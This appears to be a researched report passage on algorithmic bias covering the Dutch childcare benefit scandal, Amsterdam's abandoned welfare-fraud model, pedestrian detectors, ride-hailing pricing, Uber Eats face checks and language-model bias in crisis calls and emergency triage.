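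The government's criteria for recognising victims help to separate the model's role from that of officials. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary listed five signs that officials had treated a parent with prejudice:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the parent's case individually.
- They asked for too many documents.
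- They conducted a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They did not ask again when information was missing.
- They rejected or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

The risk model influenced which families came under suspicion, but officials and the recovery rules determined how badly those families suffered. If the authority had chosen claims at random, without a model, but kept its harsh approach, it would have ruined other families, though probably fewer foreign ones. If it had reclaimed only what a family could not justify, a false positive would usually have meant a delay and some paperwork.

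A rough calculation also suggests that the model selected only a minority of the victims. If officials checked 100 high-scoring claims a month from January 2013 to October 2018, the model selected about 7,000 claims. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. The calculation is uncertain because the authority also said it checked every claim that scored above 0.8, which could have been many more. But it fits Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) overstates the model's role when it attributes tens of thousands of false accusations to the model's design.

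The authority also made the discrimination harder to discover by telling the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, a statement it did not correct until April 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for misusing nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)) and the ministry another €3.7 million for the blacklist (DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)).

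### Compensation

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000. They had been awarded an average of €40,418, or about €1.8 billion in total. These awards do not include compensation for further losses, which more than 20,000 parents had claimed by June 2026.

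The government wants to settle these additional claims by the end of 2027. In September 2026, the foundation that four in five claimants choose was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

The number of genuine victims is disputed. According to the newspaper NRC, as reported in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the government wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If so, at most about 24,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims. The state secretary called the NRC report incorrect and incomplete, arguing that old mailing records show only that the authority sent a letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to reassess everyone, so the dispute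 will probably remain unresolved.

Money also cannot repair all the harm. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that some affected families had children taken into care, and that the government has not yet carried out a promised review of those cases. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

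### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes how the city tried to avoid a similar disaster when it built a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers had previously read the applications and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The model, called Smart Check, would take over the caseworkers' screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

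The city took many precautions. It carried out data protection, human rights and ethics assessments, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. It used only 15 inputs, none of them a protected characteristic, and chose a type of model whose scores people can explain. It gave its code and documentation to journalists, whose analysis appears in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Before using the model on real decisions, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants.

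The training data, which came from past investigations, were a weakness. The labels recorded whether an application deserved investigation, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

The original model gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
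|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not deserve investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the last row and against non-Dutch applicants in the other rows, the same kind of conflict as in the dispute over COMPAS. The city chose to equalise the second row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

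This choice had a drawback, because

$$\text{false positive share}=\text{false positive rate}\times\text{share of the group not deserving investigation}$$

The table implies that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the data did not deserve investigation. Even if the city had made the false positive shares equal, the non-Dutch among these applicants would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as the Dutch.

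### Reweighting and the live pilot

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. This invented example shows how the method works:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, deserved investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
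| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality made no difference, divided by the actual number. In the weighted data, half of each group deserved investigation. A model trained on this data is therefore less likely to give high scores to people whose other characteristics suggest a non-Western nationality.

The original model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Reweighting nearly eliminated this difference, but it made the model worse for full-time parents, whose false positive rate had already been higher than other applicants'.

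From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to screen all new applications. The groups it wrongly flagged more often were now largely the opposite ones:

| | Dutch or non-Dutch applicants | Men or women |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in the first test | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Much smaller gap | Men |
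| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, but the new applicants may have differed from those in the old investigations. In the invented example, the weights correct for a difference of 40% to 60%. If the two groups among new applicants were equally likely to deserve investigation, the same correction could bias the model in the opposite direction.

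The pilot also failed on efficiency. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The threshold for flagging people was probably too low, since the model was trained on data in which most applications deserved investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. In November 2023 the city announced it was abandoning the project.

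### Can fraud scoring be fair?

Paul de Koning, who worked on Amsterdam's welfare AI project for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it threatened welfare recipients' rights in ways no technical adjustment could fix (Guo and Geiger, 2025, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, copy published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund).

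The results give de Zwart's side a good deal of support. Amsterdam had time and expertise and wanted to avoid discrimination, but its correction for one group made things worse for another and did not carry over to new applicants. Better software would not make the labels less subjective or resolve the conflict between definitions of fairness. People on benefits may also reject a system that passes its tests. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that even a right of appeal would increase their trust in AI only slightly.

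But one failed pilot cannot show that a fair model is impossible. Amsterdam tried one correction, then ran the corrected model for three months with a poorly chosen threshold. More importantly, caseworkers were biased too. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, so abandoning the model did not make the process fair.

The other interpretation is that the testing worked. The city decided in advance what it wanted, measured errors for each group, and stopped when the model failed. The tax authority used nationality in its model for years and removed it only when it stopped being useful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

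Still, Amsterdam's first round of testing did not prevent harm. The reweighted model looked fair on old applications, and the city discovered the new bias only after using it on real people, some of whom faced unjustified investigations. Because the pilot replaced the caseworkers completely, the city could not compare their decisions with the model's on the same applications. Running the model alongside the caseworkers, without acting on its flags, could have revealed the problem with less harm to applicants. It is also unclear whether the city would have stopped if the model had been biased but efficient.

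The tax authority still uses algorithms to select people for checks. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the data protection regulator found half of the algorithms it examined to be inadequately justified. The tax authority called that conclusion exaggerated, because the regulator had only questioned in its letter whether the algorithms complied with data protection law.

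## Pedestrian detection and ride-hailing

A driverless car has to detect pedestrians within a fraction of a second, and it can kill someone it misses. Researchers have tested whether software that detects pedestrians in camera images misses some groups more often than others. They found a large gap between children and adults, while the evidence of a gap by skin colour has weakened. Ride-hailing and delivery companies raise different questions, because their software sets fares and controls which drivers and couriers can log in to work.

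### How a camera finds a pedestrian

A pedestrian detector takes an image and returns boxes that it predicts contain a person, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train the detector on street pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around each pedestrian. Some detectors first pick out regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. Others do both in one step, which is faster but usually less accurate.

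The developers also choose a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, on pictures from European cities. The detector missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold, 20% at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75. With a low threshold, a detector finds more people but also produces more boxes with nobody in them, which can make a car brake hard for no reason. That is dangerous too.

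Testers need a rule for deciding whether a box has found someone. They compare it with the box a human drew:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

Most studies count a person as detected if the overlap is above 50%. Suppose the detector's box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left. The overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%, so the person counts as detected. Under a stricter rule that requires 75%, the same box counts as a failure.

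### Children, and women at night

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four street-image datasets, one shot entirely at night. Two people labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, so the test left out the hardest cases.

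Four of the detectors look for many kinds of object, and the other four look only for pedestrians. Averaging the published miss rates within each type gives these figures:

| Miss rate | Four general detectors | Four pedestrian detectors | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9.3% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| Children | 34.9% | 52.9% | 43.9% |
| Men | 7.0% | 33.6% | 20.3% |
| Women | 7.8% | 35.2% | 21.5% |
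| Light-skinned people | 6.2% | 54.1% | 30.1% |
| Dark-skinned people | 3.6% | 55.8% | 29.7% |

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was significant for every detector, and in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and picture set. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study of older detection methods, which also missed children more often than adults, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4.

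The average understates the relative gap between children and adults for the general detectors. These detectors were much better overall, but they missed children 3.7 times as often as adults, compared with 1.4 times for the pedestrian detectors. A developer who picked the most accurate detector would therefore protect everyone better, but adults would gain more than children.

Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had affected the result by randomly removing up to 80% of the adults, and the gap barely changed. Removing adults could not make the sample of children larger or more varied, but 591 children are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a 20-point gap.

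The gap in miss rates between men and women was 1.19 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant, and 0.09 points in daylight. At night, the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. All eight missed women more often, six of them significantly so. Women's shorter average height cannot alone explain a gap that nearly disappears in daylight. Clothing might contribute, but the study did not label it.

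The gap between children and adults also appeared to grow at night, from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points. This increase is much less certain because, judging by the published percentages, the night pictures contained only 71 children. Rain made the detectors worse for everyone but hardly changed the gaps.

### Why the skin-colour gap shrank

The study by Li and colleagues was originally titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, and its first version reported that detectors were 7.52 points worse at finding dark-skinned people than light-skinned people. In the revised version, detectors were 0.44 points worse at finding light-skinned people. The introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, which seems to be left over from the earlier draft.

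Both versions used 3,513 skin-tone labels, so new labels do not explain the change. The researchers presumably changed how they ran or scored the detectors. The revised average also combines four general detectors, which all missed light-skinned people more often, with four pedestrian detectors, three of which missed dark-skinned people more often. All these results come from one set of American street pictures, in which the pedestrian detectors missed more than half of the people with skin-tone labels. No carmaker could use a detector that bad, so the general detectors are probably the better guide.

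The idea that detectors work less well for dark-skinned pedestrians goes back to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). The researchers used the same American collection and classified people with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. They counted types 1 to 3 as light and types 4 to 6 as dark. To make the labels reliable, they included only people who took up at least 10,000 pixels.

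The researchers tested eight detectors and measured average precision, a score out of 100% that rises when a detector finds people and falls when its boxes are wrong. When a box had to overlap the person's labelled position by at least 75% to count, the detectors averaged 67.1% for light-skinned people and 55.9% for dark-skinned people, a gap of 11.2 points. When an overlap of 50% was enough, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%.

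Li and colleagues used the 50% rule. The two studies therefore largely agree, although they used different measures. The detectors found dark-skinned people about as often as light-skinned people, but in the older study they drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. A car can still register that somebody is there from a loose box, but it might estimate the person's position less accurately. Neither study tested whether this would change how a car drives.

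Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain, because the 2019 test included only 100 dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their score for this group could be off by up to 17 points, and that confirming a gap of five points would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. All their detectors were tested on the same 100 people, so every detector would have scored lower if those people happened to be in difficult pictures. This weakens the reassurance they took from finding the gap with every detector. Li and colleagues had 789 dark-skinned people, whose labels came from the pictures that the 2019 study had used for training.

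Wilson and colleagues checked whether differences between the pictures could explain the gap. When they removed people who were partly hidden, a gap of 12.5 points remained under the strict rule, and the gap was about as large in daytime pictures as it was overall. Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues argued in *ICON2* (2023) that research of this kind still lacked a consistent way to separate skin tone from other differences between scenes, such as crowding.

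Later papers have sometimes overstated the 2019 result. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for example, cite it as showing that detectors are 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point gap came from day and night pictures combined. At night, the detector scored higher for dark-skinned people, but the night pictures included only 15 of them.

The 2019 study also tested a possible fix. The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned ones, so the researchers gave each example of a dark-skinned person more weight. With triple weight, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for dark-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for light-skinned people. The gap narrowed by only 1.2 points, and scores varied by two or three points between training runs. There was no sign of one group losing as the other gained, which happened when Amsterdam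 reweighted its welfare model.

### Are children missed only because they are small?

Li and colleagues think children's size explains the age gap. Detectors are less accurate on small objects because they occupy few pixels. The researchers found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. This fits the explanation but does not show that size is the whole cause.

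A person's height in a picture depends on distance as well as on actual height:

$$h=\frac{fH}{d}$$

Here $h$ is the height in pixels, $H$ is the person's real height, $d$ is the distance from the camera and $f$ is a constant that depends on the camera. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away appears 55 pixels tall, as does a 1.76-metre adult 32 metres away. If only height in pixels mattered, a detector would miss these two people equally often. If it missed the child more, something else would have to contribute, such as a child's proportions and movements or a shortage of children in the training data.

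Khoshkdahan and colleagues analysed 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using records of each person's joint positions and the direction they faced. At a threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front or back, which is worrying because a person crossing the road is usually side-on to an approaching car.

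The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the larger half of the figures, those more than 110 pixels tall. The average gaps for posture and direction changed by less than 1.5 points. Detectors therefore miss some people for reasons other than size. But the data did not identify children, so the study cannot show whether any of those reasons apply to them. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would be a better test.

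Even if size explained the whole gap, that would not excuse it. In the example above, suppose a detector reliably finds anyone who appears at least 55 pixels tall. It applies the same threshold to the child and the adult, yet it detects the adult at 32 metres and the child only at 20. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those distances in 2.3 and 1.4 seconds, so it has much less time to stop for the child.

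Parked cars may make children even harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A car at the kerb that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child. Since Li and colleagues left out people who were substantially hidden, their figures may understate how often children are missed on real streets.

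### From research detectors to real cars

These studies tested publicly available detectors, not the software in commercial driverless cars. This was the main criticism of the 2019 study, and it applies equally to the later ones. According to Georgia Tech, where Wilson and colleagues worked, the team could not examine the industry's models or training data because companies do not make them public.

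The studies also used still pictures, whereas a car records many pictures a second. If a detector missed a child in 35% of pictures and each miss were independent, it would miss the child in all ten of ten consecutive pictures about once in 36,000 such sequences. The true rate would be much higher, because a child who is hard to see in one picture is usually hard to see in the next. Without tests on video, nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain.

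Many driverless cars also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar works in the dark, so it could reduce failures to detect women at night. It is less clear how much it would help detect children, who reflect fewer pulses than adults because they are smaller.

None of the studies contains crash data, so they cannot show that driverless cars hit children more often than human drivers do, or more often than they hit adults. A fair comparison would also require data on how often children and adults came into a car's path, because the two groups cross different roads at different times. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the distance at which their complete systems first detect children and adults, by day and by night.

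### Fares in Chicago

Ride-hailing companies set the price of each trip according to demand, the number of drivers nearby and other factors. Passengers rarely know what someone in another neighbourhood would pay, but Chicago requires the companies to publish anonymised trip records, which has made it possible to look for patterns in pricing.

Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan used about 100 million of these records in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (2021). The records do not give passengers' race, so the researchers matched pick-up and drop-off locations to census data. Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, with an effect size of 0.32 standard deviations. They were also higher in areas with more poverty (0.28), younger residents (0.69) and more educated residents (0.24). By the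 usual conventions, the effect for age is medium and the others are small.

With so many trips, the difference in price per mile is very unlikely to be due to chance. But such a difference can arise even if the company charges everyone by the same formula. Suppose every trip costs $2.50 plus $1 a mile. A two-mile trip costs $4.50, or $2.25 a mile, while a ten-mile trip costs $12.50, or $1.25 a mile. If people in one neighbourhood take shorter trips, perhaps because they use the service to reach a train station, they will pay more per mile on average.

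Demand is another possible explanation. Young, educated people often live near busy city centres, where many passengers compete for cars. The largest effect in the study was for age. In poorer areas on the edge of a city, a shortage of drivers might be the cause instead. Traffic matters too, because fares usually depend on time as well as distance.

These explanations weaken the claim that the software learned a racial bias, but a formula based only on demand could still have a disparate impact. The company would then have to defend the formula, for instance by showing that higher fares attract drivers to places that lack them. The published records also describe neighbourhoods rather than passengers. A white commuter travelling to a mostly Black neighbourhood counts towards its average fare, so the study cannot show that Black passengers pay more than white passengers.

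A paired test could rule out several of these explanations. Researchers could request prices at the same time for trips of equal length and expected duration, starting from neighbourhoods that differ in racial make-up but have similar numbers of waiting passengers and available drivers. Outsiders can collect the prices, but the companies have the best data on supply and demand.

Cody Cook and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that men earned about 7% more an hour than women, even though the pay formula did not use drivers' sex. They attributed the gap to men's greater experience on the platform, where they chose to drive and their higher driving speed.

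### The courier and the face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The company's app sometimes asks couriers for a selfie to check that they have not lent their account to someone else. Microsoft software or human reviewers compare the selfie with the courier's profile photograph.

On 30 April 2021, Uber Eats emailed Manjang that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, the company told him in a second message that he had failed a face check. He denied sharing the account, wrote that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a human to look at his photographs. The company replied that it stood by its decision because of "continued mismatches". Manjang sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (punishing someone for complaining about discrimination).

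Uber gave a very different account in its defence, which is summarised in the Employment Tribunals' 2022 preliminary judgment, *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*. According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021, choosing the computer for 36 and human reviewers for seven. He passed all the computer checks and failed one human check, in December 2020. Uber later recovered the selfie from that check and concluded that it was dark but probably did show him.

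Uber said it suspended Manjang's account because of that failed check and because the times and places of four login attempts on 28 and 29 April suggested that more than one person was using it. Uber admitted that its staff had sent Manjang standard messages that did not reflect what had happened, and had not passed his complaint to the right team. It restored his access in September 2021 without telling him.

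If this account is correct, people rather than the face-matching algorithm rejected Manjang, and a separate automated system then treated his log-ins as suspicious. Manjang's lawyers responded by extending the claim to human checks, which they said could also discriminate. They also alleged that the company put non-white couriers through more checks than white ones. James Farrar of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange said in a statement published by Manjang's union, the ADCU, that Uber had singled Manjang out because of his ethnicity.

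The number of checks was in dispute. Manjang wrote in 2021 that the app asked him for photographs several times a day, whereas Uber's figure of 43 checks works out at about one every five days. Uber's records for other couriers could have shown whether Black couriers faced more checks than white couriers who worked similar hours.

The best-known evidence of racial bias in face recognition is also less relevant to the case than it first appears. Tests by the US standards agency NIST found large racial gaps in false positives. When software compares a selfie with a profile photograph, a false positive lets an impostor in. A genuine courier is locked out by the opposite error, a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Manjang would have needed evidence of a racial gap in that error to show that the software put Black couriers at a disadvantage.

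Uber asked the tribunal to throw out the claim on the ground that it had no reasonable prospect of success. The tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed its decision in September 2023. These rulings decided only that the claim deserved a full hearing. The parties settled before that hearing, which was due to last 17 days in November 2024, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had helped to pay for the case. As a result, no court decided whether the checks were biased.

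The evidence that Uber treated Manjang badly is much stronger than the evidence that its algorithm was racist. By its own account, the company cut off his income partly because of a photograph that probably did show him, and it also gave him a misleading explanation and mishandled his complaint. The EHRC said he should not have needed a legal claim to understand the process. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he still works for Uber Eats, but the EHRC says the company never fully explained to him why it let him back.

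## Crisis calls and emergency triage

When someone calls about a mental health crisis, the call handler may have to choose between sending medics and police. In emergency departments, triage nurses decide which patients can wait. Language models can advise on both decisions. The evidence that their advice can be biased comes almost entirely from experiments with written cases, not from emergency services that use the models.

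### Biased advice about calling the police

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. The clinicians worked at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and the non-experts were recruited through social media and university mailing lists. Participants each read eight call summaries online, all describing a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

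The researchers randomly assigned the man's race and religion. Each summary described him as either African-American or Caucasian. Some also made clear that he was Muslim, for example by explaining why he had not drunk alcohol, while the others did not mention religion. This was a paired test because different participants read the same summary with the man's identity changed.

The study had five groups, each with about 80 to 100 clinicians and 95 to 115 non-experts. One group worked without AI. The other four received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further to create an unbiased version and a biased one. The unbiased version was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion, while the biased version was much more likely to suggest it if he was African-American or Muslim.

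The advice also came in two styles. Some participants received a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help.

Adam and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. If participants call the police for a share $p$ of the men in a group, the odds are

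$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the odds ratio is the odds for one group divided by the odds for another. Suppose participants call the police for 40% of white men. The odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.54 would make the odds for African-American men 1.03, which means a police call for 51% of them. If the figure for white men were 10%, the same odds ratio would raise it to only 15%. An odds ratio of 1.54 therefore does not mean that a police call is 54% more likely.

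This table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It compares African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| | Clinicians: African-American men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Non-experts: African-American men | Non-experts: Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
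| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Biased recommendations made both clinicians and non-experts significantly more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men. Clinical experience did not visibly reduce this effect. Participants had little chance of noticing the bias because each read a summary with only one identity and could not see that the advice would have been different for a white man.

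The researchers detected no bias against either group when participants made decisions without AI, but this doesn't show there was none. For non-experts judging African-American men, the data are compatible with an odds ratio as high as 1.50, almost as large as the 1.55 that biased recommendations produced. Adam and colleagues also point out that the summaries stated race and religion openly. A name, a voice or a photograph might have triggered prejudices that an explicit label did not.

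The clinicians' results are probably more reliable than the non-experts'. The researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, more than four for every non-expert they kept, but only 15 from clinicians.

Because the researchers made the model biased on purpose, the experiment measures how people respond to biased advice, not how common such advice is. The size of the effect also depends on how strong they made the bias. Just 2,000 short example sentences were enough to make GPT-2's recommendations consistently biased. The researchers did not test whether participants stayed biased after the advice stopped, a risk raised by the experiments with faces and AI-generated images.

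### Why flags did less harm

When the biased model only flagged a risk of violence, participants' decisions showed no significant racial or religious difference. Adam and colleagues conclude that organisations can limit the damage from a biased model by changing how they present its output.

To see why the flags worked, it helps to look at how closely people followed the advice. These odds ratios compare calls where the model suggested the police with calls where it did not:

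| | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Biased flag | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

Flags prevented biased decisions because people mostly ignored them. Ignoring them is useful if the model is biased, but a service that buys accurate software presumably wants its staff to use it. Only clinicians paid significant attention to the unbiased model's flags, and even they followed them less than its recommendations.

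It is also unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. The biased model suggested the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have found that unreasonable. If so, clinicians might have followed an equally biased model that flagged a normal number of calls. The two styles also differed in more than wording, since one gave a recommendation for every call, while the other gave no message for many calls.

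The Utah trial of bail recommendations showed that people outside the laboratory do not always follow recommendations. Judges have long experience of bail decisions, while most of Adam and colleagues' participants had probably never run a crisis hotline.

### Bias that nobody put there on purpose

The crisis-line experiment used GPT-2, which is long obsolete. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested ordinary, newer models. They gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet footage from Amazon Ring home security cameras and asked whether to call the police. The models' answers were biased in ways related to the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The study does not replicate the crisis-line experiment, because the videos were not crisis calls and the researchers tested the models' advice rather than people's response to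 it.

There is much more research on hospital patients. The largest test appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and others gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds without changing the clinical details, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York medical school where many of them work. Nine language models then gave more than 1.7 million answers on how urgent each case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

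The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients with high incomes, and advised no further testing more often for patients with low incomes.

The most striking differences were in mental health referrals, which LGBTQIA+ groups received about six to seven times as often as other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. An earlier version of the research suggests that this multiple depends heavily on the comparison. That version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 invented cases and compared each labelled patient with the same patient without a label. GPT-4o was 41% more likely to recommend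 a mental health assessment for transgender men and 73% more likely for homeless patients. These increases are large but far below sixfold. The published study also used doctors' judgements as a baseline (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025), which may account for the higher figure.

Urgency ratings varied far less in the earlier version. Only two of the nine models rated any group's urgency significantly differently from the unlabelled patient's, and the differences were about 3%. Most of the bias concerned what should happen to patients after triage, so headlines about biased AI triage can be misleading.

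Some of these differences are easier to justify than others. Homeless people have more mental illness than average, so a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about it. Sending a bisexual patient with a sprained ankle for a psychiatric assessment is much harder to defend. So is giving a richer patient a scan that a poorer patient with identical symptoms doesn't get, although extra tests don't always benefit the patient.

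Newer models have not necessarily improved. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with the same 32 labels. Its decisions varied with patients' backgrounds at least as much as GPT-4o's, and it seemed worse on several measures.

### Which patients do the models put first?

Later studies have looked more closely at urgency. Most use the Emergency Severity Index, the standard American scale, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for those who need no tests or treatment beyond an examination. Rating a patient as less urgent than they are, called undertriage, is usually more dangerous than rating them as more urgent, because the patient waits too long.

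Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, started with 205 real patients from a public database and removed those with mostly missing data. They gave each remaining patient 12 identities, combining two sexes with six racial groups, and asked seven models for an urgency rating. GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, with an average rating of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. It therefore rated the women about two-thirds of a level more urgent than the men for identical symptoms.

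Five of the seven models had significant racial differences in priority, and three gave women higher priority than men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race, sex or the combination. White men had the lowest priority in three models, in one of them tied with Asian men. These results do not support the researchers' claims that every model was biased and that white men were consistently the lowest priority.

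Many people would expect the reverse, because human triage tends to disadvantage Black patients. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a matched comparison in which African American patients received less urgent ratings than white patients and waited longer. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training, which discourages models from expressing prejudice, may have made some of them overcorrect, but they could not test this. Whatever the cause, when one patient is given unearned priority, others wait longer.

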